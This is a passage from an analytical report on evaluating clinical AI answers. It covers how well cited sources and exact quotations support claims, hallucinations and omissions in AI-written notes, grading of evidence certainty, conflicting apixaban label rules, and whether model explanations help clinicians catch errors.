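A cited source can support a false statement if the source itself is wrong or out of date. If a review article misstates the apixaban rule as "halve the dose for anyone over 80" and a model reports this accurately, the statement passes the audit and the patient may get too little of the drug. Conversely, the vaccine figure in Jeong's example was roughly right, although the cited paper was unrelated.

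Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, measured accuracy and support on the same task. GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 read reports of 97 clinical trials and judged each trial's risk of bias, or how likely its flaws were to have distorted its results. The researchers compared these judgements with those in a Cochrane systematic review. For each judgement, a search program retrieved the five most relevant passages of the trial report, and GPT-5 decided whether they supported the model's reasons.

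The models chose the same category as the human reviewers only 42% to 71% of the time. When the researchers merged the categories into two, agreement rose to between 90% and 98%, depending on the type of bias. The passages supported just 60% to 65% of the judgements.

Liang and colleagues call most of the remainder hallucination, which is probably too strong, because the search may have missed the right passage. Some correct judgements also depend on what a report omits, such as how the allocation of patients was kept secret, so no passage can confirm them. GPT-5 was also judging its own output along with that of the other two models. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that an accurate judgement is supported by its source, because reviewers who agree with a conclusion may not check where the reasons came from.

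In their audit of AI Overviews, Agnoli and colleagues found essentially no correlation (0.01) between the share of supported statements and scores on the physicians' criteria for accuracy and completeness. Overviews with no citations scored 40.4% on those criteria and overviews with citations scored 39.2%, a difference well within chance. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the sources may be poor or outdated, that Gemini may rely mainly on its training, or that it may add citations after composing the answer, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

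The measurements may also hide a relation between support rate and accuracy. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost, and checking the statements in an overview can't detect what it omits. HallOumi's errors would weaken any real correlation further. The result means that a high support rate can't replace a test of accuracy, but given these limits, it doesn't show that retrieving good sources fails to improve answers.

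A hospital has to measure whether the advice is correct separately from whether the cited sources support it. Clinicians could first judge the advice without seeing its citations, so that a respectable journal name doesn't influence them. Other reviewers could then compare each statement with its source. An unsupported claim may still be correct, but the clinician needs to find another source before acting on it for a patient.

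## Can a clinician check a claim on the spot?

A link to the right document can still leave most of the checking to the reader. If a model recommends 2.5 mg of apixaban and links to the drug label, the clinician has to find the dosing rule in a long document before comparing it with the patient's chart.

Few clinicians have time to check a claim on the spot. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* estimates that a typical model answer about a rare disease makes 28 clinical claims, and that checking them all by hand in PubMed would take about 70 minutes. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, researchers spent between 10 minutes and an hour per review evaluating and fact-checking models' answers. Clinicians often rely instead on what they already know, which doesn't help with questions outside their own field. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical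 reasoning*, an interview study with trainee general practitioners in Germany, one trainee said that noticing an error takes "a certain amount of knowledge".

### Putting the source's words beside the claim

Some designs show the supporting words next to the claim, so that the reader doesn't have to open the source. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024), the model selects short passages from the source, then writes its text from them. One version's citations were on average 45 times shorter than citations to whole documents, and people checked them in about half the time. *LAQuer* (2025) describes a system in which the reader selects a phrase in the answer and the software finds the source text behind it.

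A single cited sentence is the quickest to read, but it may not make sense alone. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four open models answer questions about long documents and cite blocks of one to 32 sentences. Citation quality was lowest with blocks of one or two sentences and usually peaked at four to eight, while the correctness of the answers hardly changed. Part of the gain may come from the scoring, since a block counts as relevant even if only one of its sentences is. A product could avoid the problem by showing the whole paragraph with the key words highlighted.

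In *HoT* (2025), people judged answers to arithmetic and reading questions nearly 25% faster when the supporting facts were highlighted, but the highlights also tended to make them believe an answer was right. With highlights, they recognised only 54.8% of the wrong answers.

### Following one claim through the checks

*Verifiable by Construction* tested whether models can attach a sufficient quotation to every clinical claim. The researchers, at Johns Hopkins University, used four US guidelines on high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of cardiovascular disease. GPT-4o-mini wrote 222 questions, three from each of 74 subsections: a factual question, a patient case and a question about how to discuss the options with a patient.

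For each question, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the relevant guideline sections, and all 14 models received the same ones, so differences between the models don't come from how well they search. Each model had to answer in two or three short sentences and attach a short, exact quotation to every claim.

In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised counselling a patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The evaluation took four steps:

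1. A language model picks out the sentences that make a checkable clinical claim, and this sentence makes one.
2. A program looks for a citation that covers the claim. Opus 5 had attached one.
3. The program searches for the quoted words in the cited section. It allows small differences in formatting, and omissions marked by an ellipsis. The quotation passed.
4. A language model acting as judge sees only the question, the claim and the quotation, and decides whether the quotation supports every point. This quotation recommends counselling about 81 mg of aspirin a day to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, but it doesn't mention 12 weeks. The claim therefore has only partial support.

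The certified claim rate is the share of all claims that pass every check. The aspirin claim fails, although the quotation supports most of it. This standard is strict but reasonable, because a clinician whose patient is ten weeks pregnant would still have to look up when to start aspirin.

The table shows the percentage of each model's claims that remained after each check. The last column also includes claims for which a later search found the missing support in the same guideline sections.

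| Model | Has a citation | Has an exact quotation | Has at least partial support | Has full support (certified claim rate) | After the later search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
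| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

Many of the weakest models' claims failed the early checks. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes ended with an uncited summary, and 31% of its quotations didn't match the source. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 almost always quoted the source exactly, but they quoted too little of it.

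A reader is less likely to be able to check a whole answer than a single claim. GPT-5.4 made about 2.4 claims per question. If each had an independent 75.6% chance of full support, a reader could check about half of the answers completely from the quotations. For Opus 5, which made about three claims per question and had a lower rate of full support, the share would be about 5%. The true shares are probably higher, because claims without full support tend to cluster in the same answers.

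### Why exact quotations fall short

The researchers sorted the failures into four kinds. Opus 5 had 401 claims with an exact quotation that didn't fully support them:

- In 347, the model added a point that the quotation doesn't mention, such as the 12 weeks.
- In 40, it made a recommendation stronger, for example by turning "may consider" into "should".
- In nine, it extended a statement about one group of patients to a wider group.
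- In five, it presented an association as a cause.

Additions are by far the most common failure, but the other kinds may be more dangerous. A longer quotation can often supply a missing detail, but it can't correct a claim that is stronger than the guideline. A hurried reader may overlook a change from "may" to "should" when everything else matches.

Opus 5 also wrote longer sentences, which contain more points to support. The extra length explains only a small part of its gap with GPT-5.4. Among claims with an exact quotation, 38% of Opus 5's had full support, compared with 77% of GPT-5.4's. If Opus 5 had written the same mix of short, medium and long claims as GPT-5.4, about 45% of its claims would have had full support.

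The instructions mattered more. The researchers had asked for a "short" passage, which may have led some models to quote too little. When they asked for a passage that supports every point of the claim, the certified claim rate rose to 54.0% for Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4, and the quotations became about 27% longer on average. The 37.1% therefore partly reflects how the researchers worded the task, and a hospital or vendor could change that wording with little effort.

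Most of the missing support was in the text the models had read. DeepSeek-V4-Flash searched those guideline sections for passages that would support Opus 5's additions and found them for 316 of 345 claims. Counting these raises the share with full support from 37.1% to 85.1%. But the same model found the passages and rated whether they were sufficient, and the study reports no human check of those ratings. The search also can't show that Opus 5 used those passages when it wrote its answers.

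### How far to trust these figures

DeepSeek-V4-Flash also judged whether quotations supported claims. To test it, two of the researchers labelled 70 claim-quotation pairs without seeing its verdicts. Both agreed with the model on all 30 pairs it had marked as fully supported. Of the 30 it had marked as partially supported, they considered four or five fully supported. The model was therefore somewhat too strict, and the certified claim rates may be several points too low.

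Other judges might have been stricter. Among claims with an exact quotation, the share with full support fell from 77% to 64% for GPT-5.4 and from 38% to 30% for Opus 5 when Grok 4.3 was the judge. Opus 5's certified claim rate varied from 37.1% to 43.4% across the study's three runs. The large difference between the two models persisted throughout, but small differences between models mean little.

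The questions favoured the models because GPT-4o-mini wrote each one from a particular subsection, and the models received that subsection for about 92% of them. Results may be worse in practice, where clinicians also ask questions that no guideline answers or that depend on details scattered across a chart. The results also measure only whether a reader can check the claims, not whether the claims are correct.

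A separate study similarly found that exact quotations were not always sufficient evidence. In *Show Your Work*, Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) gave three models the abstracts of 200 cancer trials and asked whether each trial accepted patients with localized cancer, metastatic cancer or both. The models had to support their answers with exact quotations. They did so in 83% to 91% of runs, but other models acting as judges accepted only 48% to 79% of the quotations as sufficient, depending on the model and the judge.

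Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy also fell from 78.5% to 72.5% when it had to add a quotation, while the accuracy of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash didn't change significantly. All three models declined to answer slightly more often, which isn't necessarily a fault, because some abstracts don't contain the answer.

### Citations in rare-disease cases

*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* took a different approach, in which software stores each medical fact with its source before anyone asks a question. The researchers wrote 36 cases about three pairs of nerve and muscle diseases that doctors can easily confuse, such as Duchenne and Becker muscular dystrophy. They first tested what models cite without this software.

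GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3 gave no relevant PubMed IDs when the prompt didn't ask for citations. Sonnet gave 89 references by author and year, but the researchers couldn't trace any of them to a specific paper. A PubMed search for one of them, "Wolfe et al., 2016", returned more than 600 results.

When the prompt required PubMed numbers, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 577. Of these, 15.3% belonged to papers in the right field, 78.9% belonged to papers in unrelated fields, and 5.9% didn't exist. The share in the right field was 11.8% for Sonnet and 10.4% for DeepSeek. PubMed numbers its records largely in sequence, so an invented number usually belongs to some real paper. Software that checks citations therefore has to compare the title as well as confirm that the number exists.

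The researchers' own system stores facts in a knowledge graph, a network in which each link states a relation between two things. For example, one link records that children with Duchenne dystrophy typically show Gowers' sign, using their hands to push themselves up from the floor, at age three to five. It works in three stages:

1. Two language models extract such facts from about 2,000 PubMed abstracts. Each fact keeps its PubMed number and a quotation from the abstract. Another set of facts comes from curated references.
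2. When a user describes a case, a program retrieves the relevant facts, an average of 181 per case.
3. GPT-4.1 writes the answer from these facts, with instructions to keep the PubMed numbers attached.

Every citation led to a real paper in the right field, but only 37% of the claims in the system's answers had one. The paper still calls the answers 100% verifiable because the system stores the list of facts it retrieved. That is an overstatement, because the prompt also instructed GPT-4.1 to add its own clinical expertise, so some of the other 63% may have no source in the graph. In two of the 36 cases, the model's output included a statement that the graph lacked evidence, and none of its claims had a citation.

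The models tested on their own had no search, so the comparison with them measured how well they could reproduce PubMed numbers from training. It isn't a fair test of products that clinicians use, and it doesn't show that a graph is better than ordinary retrieval.

To address this, the researchers also gave GPT-4.1 passages of text from largely the same sources. It produced no verifiable citations, and they conclude that traceability requires graph structure. But they had removed the PubMed numbers from the passages, so GPT-4.1 could not copy them, and the prompt asked only for the source's name where possible, such as "per GeneReviews". A fair test would attach a number to each passage and ask the model to repeat it. The models in *Verifiable by Construction* worked with labelled sections of ordinary text, and 11 of the 14 cited a section for more than 90% of their claims.

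The study's main score, the "provenance gap", is also flawed. It is roughly the share of expected clinical points that an answer covers minus the share of claims with a reliable citation. Lower is better, so an answer that covers nothing would get a perfect score of zero. Neither the model with text passages nor the model without any sources gave a verifiable citation, so the first scored better (0.69 versus 0.74) only because it covered fewer points.

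The researchers also inserted 15 false statements into the evidence. GPT-4.1 still gave the correct answer in 12 cases, gave a contradictory answer in one, and repeated the false statement in two. One of those two answers was that patients with Duchenne dystrophy should not take corticosteroids, which are a standard treatment. The 12 correct answers are reassuring for the patient but also show that the model's answers often depart from its sources, which is a risk when the evidence has changed.

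### What each design guarantees and costs

| Design | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation with a software check | The quoted words appear in the source | More text to read, and sometimes fewer or less accurate answers |
| Evidence graph | Each stored fact has an identified source | Work to build and update it, and no help outside its subject |
| Second model that checks support | Nothing about any single claim, though it can remove many weak ones | False alarms, missed errors and extra computing |
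| Refusal when no source is found | No unsourced answer, if software enforces the rule | Unanswered questions, including some the model would have got right |

Software can guarantee exact quotations rather than just ask the model for them. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) tests two ways to do this, one that constrains what the model can cite and one that replaces its citation with the closest matching passage. Both improved the identification of evidence, but the passages matched the meaning of the claims less well, so an exact quotation can still be the wrong one.

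With an evidence graph, much of the checking happens earlier, when someone builds the graph. The rare-disease graph covers six diseases, and one researcher curated its core facts. It also lacks some treatment details, such as doses, that appear in full papers but not in abstracts. For a drug like apixaban, a clinician needs those details most.

A second model can filter answers by checking their quotations. When Windisch and colleagues kept only the answers whose quotations a judge model accepted, Claude Opus 4.5's classification score rose from 0.78 to between 0.86 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect. The filter set aside roughly 30% of the model's answers, which a person would then have to review. A model could also usefully judge its own quotations. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of legal citations, notes that false alarms in such checks add to the reviewer's work and missed errors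 give false reassurance.

The checker also needs access to the sources. In the rare-disease study, three judge models rated how verifiable the answers were on a scale of 1 to 5. They gave the graph system 4.59 and the model without sources 4.34. When the researchers gave the judges a report on which PubMed numbers existed and what those papers were about, the scores changed to 4.65 and 1.38, because the judges had previously been rating how well referenced the text looked.

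Refusal is the simplest option to request. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) instructs the model to reply "Insufficient evidence in provided sources" if the retrieved documents don't contain the answer. The study presents this as preventing the model from filling gaps from memory, but a model can ignore an instruction. Software can reliably block an answer that has no citation. Checking whether the cited passage is sufficient is harder, and this is where the strongest models fail.

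### Exact quotation and selective quotation

A quotation can pass every check and still mislead by what it leaves out. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), which describes an early quoting system called GopherCite, acknowledges that quotation doesn't rule out cherry-picked evidence.

Omitting a few words from the apixaban label can make it appear to support the wrong dose. Suppose a model recommends 2.5 mg for an 82-year-old who weighs 75 kg and has normal creatinine, and so meets only the age criterion. The model quotes the label's sentence on the 2.5 mg dose, but replaces the words "at least two" with an ellipsis and resumes at the age criterion. Every remaining word is in the label, in the right order, so the quotation could pass the software check in *Verifiable by Construction*. A judge that sees only the quotation would probably find that it fully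 supports the recommendation. Quotations with an ellipsis were rare in that study, but a stricter check could forbid ellipses in quoted dosing rules.

Selective evidence can also come from the source itself. Seven abstracts from the cancer trials that Windisch and colleagues used mentioned only metastatic disease, although the full papers showed that patients with localized disease could also join. If a model quoted one of these abstracts exactly, the quotation would support the wrong answer without revealing the error.

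Showing the surrounding paragraph would reveal the missing "at least two", but not a fact that appears only in the full paper. To find such a fact, the system has to look for evidence against its own claim, as the GopherCite paper suggests. For a dosing rule, an easier remedy is to display the whole rule beside the patient's age, weight and creatinine.

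## Does the explanation fit this patient, and is the evidence strong enough?

Displaying a dosing rule beside the patient's age, weight and creatinine helps only if those numbers are right. A model can invent a finding, such as a weight of 58 kg for a patient nobody has weighed. It can omit one, such as an antifungal on the drug list, or misread one, such as by taking last year's creatinine as today's. Any of these errors can change an apixaban dose, and an accurate quotation from the drug label won't reveal them.

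### How often models get the patient wrong

Most of the evidence comes from summaries and visit notes, but it is relevant to rationales because they usually start with a summary of the case. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of primary care consultations. Doctors compared the notes with the transcripts sentence by sentence. They found invented content in 1.47% of note sentences and judged that the notes had left out relevant information from 3.45% of transcript sentences.

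The doctors classed 44% of the inventions and 16.7% of the omissions as major, meaning that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Asgari and colleagues therefore consider an invention more likely to cause harm than an omission. But omissions were much more common overall, so there were 286 major omissions and 84 major inventions, or about two major omissions for every three notes and one major invention for every five.

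Improving the instructions in one kind of prompt over four versions reduced major omissions from 61 to none across 25 notes. The researchers compared the versions on the same consultations, so the final prompt may do worse on new ones.

Commercial products still make these errors. *One note in three* (2026) examined 565 notes on 142 consultations from three AI scribes, which draft visit notes from the conversation. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), reports that 31.3% of those notes had at least one verified error. The largest group of errors was missing or wrong information about allergies and drugs. Two of the three products recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations.

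Error rates may be higher when a model has to argue for a treatment. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework* tested reasoning about emergency stroke care and found average rates of 33.6% for hallucination and 38.5% for omission when models worked alone. Dividing the task among several cooperating agents reduced these to 20.6% and 24.5%. These rates differ from Asgari's per-sentence figures partly because the studies count errors differently.

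### Checking an explanation against the record

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, automated the comparison between a text and the patient's record:

1. A language model splits the text into separate statements.
2. For each statement, search software finds the most relevant facts in the patient's notes, up to 50 of them.
3. The language model judges whether those facts support the statement, fail to support it or don't address it.

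One summary stated that doctors had intubated a patient because of worsening septic shock. According to the notes, they had done so for a procedure, and the system flagged the statement. The patient had septic shock and needed a breathing tube, so a reader who checked only those two facts would have missed the false link between them.

A fact-checking system matched the clinicians' majority verdict for up to 92.7% of sentences in machine-written summaries for 100 patients. The highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%, and Chung and colleagues suggest that the system checks facts better than the average clinician. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 88.5% measures how often individual clinicians agreed with each other, and a majority view varies less than individual judgments. Most of the statements were also well supported and easy to agree on. When at least one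 clinician had marked a single-fact statement as unsupported, the clinicians agreed only 34% of the time.

Part of that disagreement may come from the difficulty of separating inference from invention. If a chart records a creatinine of 3.5 mg/dL without comment, most doctors would conclude that the patient has severe kidney impairment, even though those words are not in the record. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that strict checks miscount such inferences as hallucinations. An explanation can avoid this problem by giving the recorded value, its date and the conclusion drawn from it, so the clinician can check each one.

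VeriFact can't detect what a text leaves out. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 AI chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. Language models are also poor at detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues gave model reviewers pairs of notes that differed by one error and tested whether they could identify the faulty note. On a scale where chance is 0.5, the reviewers scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was a missing fact.

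The reviewers did better when they listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. But the more sensitive of two such methods caught only 36.9% of the notes with an omission, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. When Asgari and colleagues added a similar list as a step before writing the note, major omissions rose to 47, from 24 with an ordinary prompt. Listing the facts seems to help a model check a note more than write one, although the two studies used different models.

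Lin and colleagues trained software on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a record a clinician would include in a summary. The software then flags the sentences most likely to be included that are missing from a machine-written summary. Two clinicians reviewed its top ten candidates for each of 25 admissions. On average, 5.6 of the ten were meaningful omissions according to at least one clinician, compared with 3.3 for a method that used a language model to judge importance. Software trained this way will also learn not to flag whatever clinicians habitually leave out.

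Dosing explanations are easier to check for omissions than summaries, because the drug's label identifies most of the facts that matter. For apixaban, a hospital could require every explanation to state the indication, age, weight, latest creatinine and any interacting drugs, and use software to flag missing items.

### When the record is wrong or incomplete

Checking an explanation against the record assumes that the record is correct, but Chung and colleagues acknowledge that charts contain errors. A study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026 found that models can repeat false medical claims from realistic hospital notes, according to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* For part of the study, the researchers inserted a single false recommendation into real discharge notes, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*.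 Eyal Klang, one of the researchers, told HealthExec that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

A question can also refer to something that doesn't exist. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, 100 questions about orthodontics. They planted a fictitious item, such as a bracket system or a treatment protocol, in 45 of the questions. Of the 500 replies, 89.8% contained something unsupported, but most of these faults were citations that the researchers couldn't verify. Only 13.0% of replies contained an error that could alter treatment, by the researchers' definition.

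The 13.0% doesn't estimate how often such errors occur in practice, because the researchers designed nearly half the questions to mislead. If all 65 of these replies were to questions with a planted item, the rate for those questions would be 29%. The scoring was also crude, since for planted protocols it relied on reply length and the absence of hedging phrases. The serious errors clustered strongly on particular questions, which is more useful for a hospital to know. A false premise that misled one model tended to mislead the others, so here too a second model would have offered little protection.

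Often the problem is a missing fact, and the model should ask for it. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from 500 exam questions, and five frontier models still chose one of the remaining answers 55% to 81% of the time. The models gave inappropriate answers to an average of 78% of 191 open-ended questions that physicians had written to be difficult, and to 30% of 861 more ordinary health questions. Instructions that stressed safety reduced these rates but left many failures. Because an exam format pushes a model to pick an answer, the open-ended results are a better guide to how models respond when, for example, a clinician asks for an apixaban dose without giving the patient's weight.

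### From knowing a guideline to using it

A model that has the patient's facts right still needs evidence that applies to them. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested this step directly. Their Med Evidence Bench has 1,536 items at three levels:

- 319 multiple-choice questions ask what a named guideline recommends.
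- 852 short scenarios state the clinical question and supply the facts needed to answer it.
- 365 scenarios present a real patient's full laboratory report, with little background and no stated problem.

The last group is closest to practice, because the model has to work out what the question is. One published item concerns a patient with fatty liver disease. A thorough reader of the patient's report would notice that age, two liver enzymes and the platelet count are enough to calculate FIB-4, an index of liver scarring. The reader would then calculate it, find the applicable guideline threshold, judge the patient's risk and suggest a next step.

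Fourteen clinicians helped develop the benchmark, which breaks the expected answers into 6,411 criteria. Each criterion that makes a medical claim links to a passage in a specific version of a source. A model's score is the points it earns divided by the points available, and an answer with any of the listed safety errors earns no points.

The ten systems scored between 0.975 and 0.997 on the guideline questions, so the weakest got 311 of 319 right. Scores fell to between 0.292 and 0.658 on the short scenarios, and to between 0.182 and 0.447 on the laboratory reports. Baichuan-M4, a Chinese medical model, led on the short scenarios. OpenEvidence ranked seventh on the short scenarios but first on the laboratory reports, where GPT-5.6 scored 0.313.

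For the laboratory reports, Zhao and colleagues also scored each stage of the reasoning:

| Stage | Mean score | Range across the ten systems |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant findings | 0.770 | 0.583–0.880 |
| Calculating indices and scores | 0.392 | 0.191–0.624 |
| Matching the case to evidence | 0.165 | 0.090–0.344 |
| Applying the evidence to the patient | 0.366 | 0.207–0.702 |
| Recommending next steps | 0.160 | 0.082–0.246 |
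| Avoiding the listed critical errors | 0.955 | 0.926–0.982 |

The models usually identified the abnormal findings but lost most of the points for using them. The lowest scores should be read with caution because answers had to state the relevant rule and name a source to earn points for matching evidence, but the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case. Every system scored higher on applying evidence than on matching it, so models probably often used a suitable rule without stating it. The prompt may also have lowered the scores for recommendations, since it didn't clearly ask for next steps.

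An unstated rule is still a defect in the explanation for a clinician, who cannot check a claim of "high risk of scarring" that comes with no index, threshold or guideline. But a better prompt may easily fix this omission, whereas not calculating the index is a failure of reasoning.

The material was in Chinese and relied mostly on Chinese guidelines, so an answer based on an equivalent international guideline may have earned no credit. Longer answers also scored higher, by about 0.058 per 1,000 characters. Adjusting for length lowered OpenEvidence's score on the laboratory reports from 0.447 to 0.424 and left the ranking there unchanged, so length explains little of the result. A language model graded the answers. It agreed well with three physicians overall, but less well on whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly, which was also where the physicians disagreed most with each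 other. No physicians took the test, so a good doctor's score is unknown.

The benchmark's developers checked whether each guideline they cited applied to the case. For each criterion, they compared the case with the source's target population, age range, symptoms, other illnesses and drugs. They also compared the type of test, units, threshold, country and version. They then labelled the criterion "verified", "insufficient evidence" or "applicability mismatch". A hospital could have reviewers apply the same labels to a sample of a model's explanations.

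### How certain is the evidence, and how strong is the recommendation?

Evidence can apply to a patient and still be weak. Many guideline bodies, including the World Health Organization, rate its certainty on the four levels from high to very low with a system called GRADE. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons:

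- The studies have flaws that could bias their results.
- Their results conflict.
- Their patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in question, which GRADE calls indirectness.
- They include too few patients or events for a precise estimate.
- Studies with unwelcome results have probably gone unpublished.

Reviewers can also raise the rating of observational evidence, for example when an effect is very large.

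GRADE judges the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. A guideline panel makes a strong recommendation, typically worded "we recommend", when it is confident that the benefits outweigh the harms for nearly all patients. When the balance is close, or depends on what the patient values, it makes a conditional recommendation, worded "we suggest". Low certainty usually leads to a conditional recommendation, but a panel may strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if the patient would otherwise probably die.

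"Studies show that apixaban is safer than warfarin" conveys none of this. A better explanation would cite ARISTOTLE, a randomised trial of 18,201 patients with atrial fibrillation, in which major bleeding affected 2.13% of patients a year on apixaban and 3.09% on warfarin. That is about one fewer major bleed for every 100 patients treated with apixaban for a year. The explanation should also mention that the trial excluded people with a creatinine above 2.5 mg/dL or a creatinine clearance below 25 mL per minute. The trial is direct evidence for a patient with a creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL, but indirect and less certain evidence for someone with severe kidney impairment.

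An explanation needs to identify whom the researchers studied, what they compared, how large the effect was and how certain it is. If it cites a guideline, it should keep the strength of the guideline's wording. Models don't reliably do this. In *Verifiable by Construction*, some claims changed "may consider" to "should". Med Evidence Bench includes this requirement in its criteria, which distinguish "suggestive of" from "diagnostic of". It also records document type, certainty of evidence and strength of recommendation separately, because a respected body can issue a recommendation based on weak evidence.

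### Retracted, outdated and conflicting sources

A paper may be retracted after a model has been trained on it. In May 2020, a study in *The Lancet* of about 96,000 hospital patients with COVID-19 linked hydroxychloroquine to more deaths. Three of its authors retracted it within two weeks because they couldn't verify the data. Randomised trials later found that the drug didn't help these patients, so a model that cited the retracted study when advising against the drug would give sound advice but support it with unreliable evidence.

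Databases such as PubMed mark retracted papers, and software can check for that mark when it confirms that a reference exists. This check won't catch a review or guideline that relied on a paper later retracted. Someone has to trace which conclusions depended on that paper.

A guideline can go out of date without being marked as outdated. In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force advised that people in their sixties at raised cardiovascular risk could decide with their doctor whether to take daily aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke. In 2022 it recommended against starting aspirin for this purpose at 60 or older. An exact quotation from the 2016 document would still pass a citation check. Med Evidence Bench used the latest valid version of each document unless its reviewers had confirmed that the differences between versions didn't matter. A clinical tool could apply the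 same rule and show the guideline's date beside the advice.

Current guidelines can also conflict. American cardiology guidelines define high blood pressure as 130/80 or above, and European ones as 140/90 or above, so a patient at 134/84 has hypertension only under the American definition. When sources conflicted, Zhao and colleagues compared the sources' populations, conditions and recommendations, and experts resolved what remained unclear. A model can't consult an expert panel when answering a clinician, but its answer can include the fact that the guidelines differ and which one it follows.

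### One patient, three official answers

Official drug labels can conflict for the same patient. Suppose a 70-year-old with atrial fibrillation weighs 80 kg and has a creatinine of 3.5 mg/dL. The Cockcroft–Gault formula gives a creatinine clearance of (140 − 70) × 80 / (72 × 3.5), or about 22 mL per minute, for a man and about 19 for a woman. Both values indicate severe kidney impairment.

| Official document | Relevant rule | Result for this patient |
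|---|---|---|
| US label | 2.5 mg if at least two of the age, weight and creatinine criteria hold; only creatinine does | 5 mg twice daily |
| EU product information | 2.5 mg if clearance is 15–29 mL per minute | 2.5 mg twice daily |
| Australian product information | Not to be used if clearance is below 25 mL per minute | No apixaban |

A model might recommend 2.5 mg to a doctor in Chicago and quote the EU document. The source is real, the quotation is exact and fully supports the dose, and the patient's facts are right. The advice still departs from the US label, and a doctor who didn't know that the labels differ would see nothing wrong in the explanation.

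The disagreement reflects thin evidence. ARISTOTLE, the main trial, excluded patients like this one, so regulators had to extrapolate from people with healthier kidneys and from measurements of the drug in the blood. Apixaban builds up when the kidneys are weak, which favours a lower dose, but too low a dose may fail to prevent a stroke. For the doctor in Chicago, a good system would recommend 5 mg under the US label, because the patient meets only one criterion for a lower dose. Its explanation would also include the trial exclusion and the lower EU dose. The doctor might then reasonably ask a kidney specialist.

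A hospital shouldn't rely on the model to infer which country's rules apply. It can specify the jurisdiction in the system's settings and restrict dosing advice to the local label. To test these settings, the hospital could submit the same patient's case twice, changing only the country. Unlike a change of units or wording, this should alter both the dose and the reason for it.

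## Do explanations help clinicians catch the model's errors?

The model's reason for giving the 82-year-old 5 mg of apixaban, "Creatinine is below 1.5", is true but insufficient. A doctor could notice that it leaves out age and weight and catch the mistake, or could find the wrong dose more persuasive than if the model had given no reason.

Average accuracy doesn't show whether explanations help clinicians catch the model's errors. Suppose a doctor and a model disagree on 100 cases, and the model is right in 90. With explanations, the doctor accepts 90% of the right advice instead of 80%, but also 60% of the wrong advice instead of 30%. The doctor then corrects nine more errors and makes three more. Accuracy improves, although the doctor accepts twice as many of the model's mistakes. If the model were right in only 50 of the 100 cases, accuracy would fall at the same acceptance rates, because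 the doctor would correct five more errors but make 15 more.

A trial therefore has to report separately how often clinicians accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice. It also has to compare the number of errors clinicians adopt with the number of wrong recommendations. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of software that suggests diagnoses without language-model explanations. Pathologists adopted an error from the software in 12 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 0.2%. But the software was wrong in only 120 readings, so they adopted its error in 10% of the readings where it was wrong.

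### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that tested several forms of explanation. Each of 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group received no advice. The other three each saw GPT-4's diagnosis in a different format: a standard answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning.

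| | Standard answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists in the group | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-4's (first) diagnosis correct | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Gain in accuracy over no advice, in percentage points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Followed a right diagnosis, explanation correct | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
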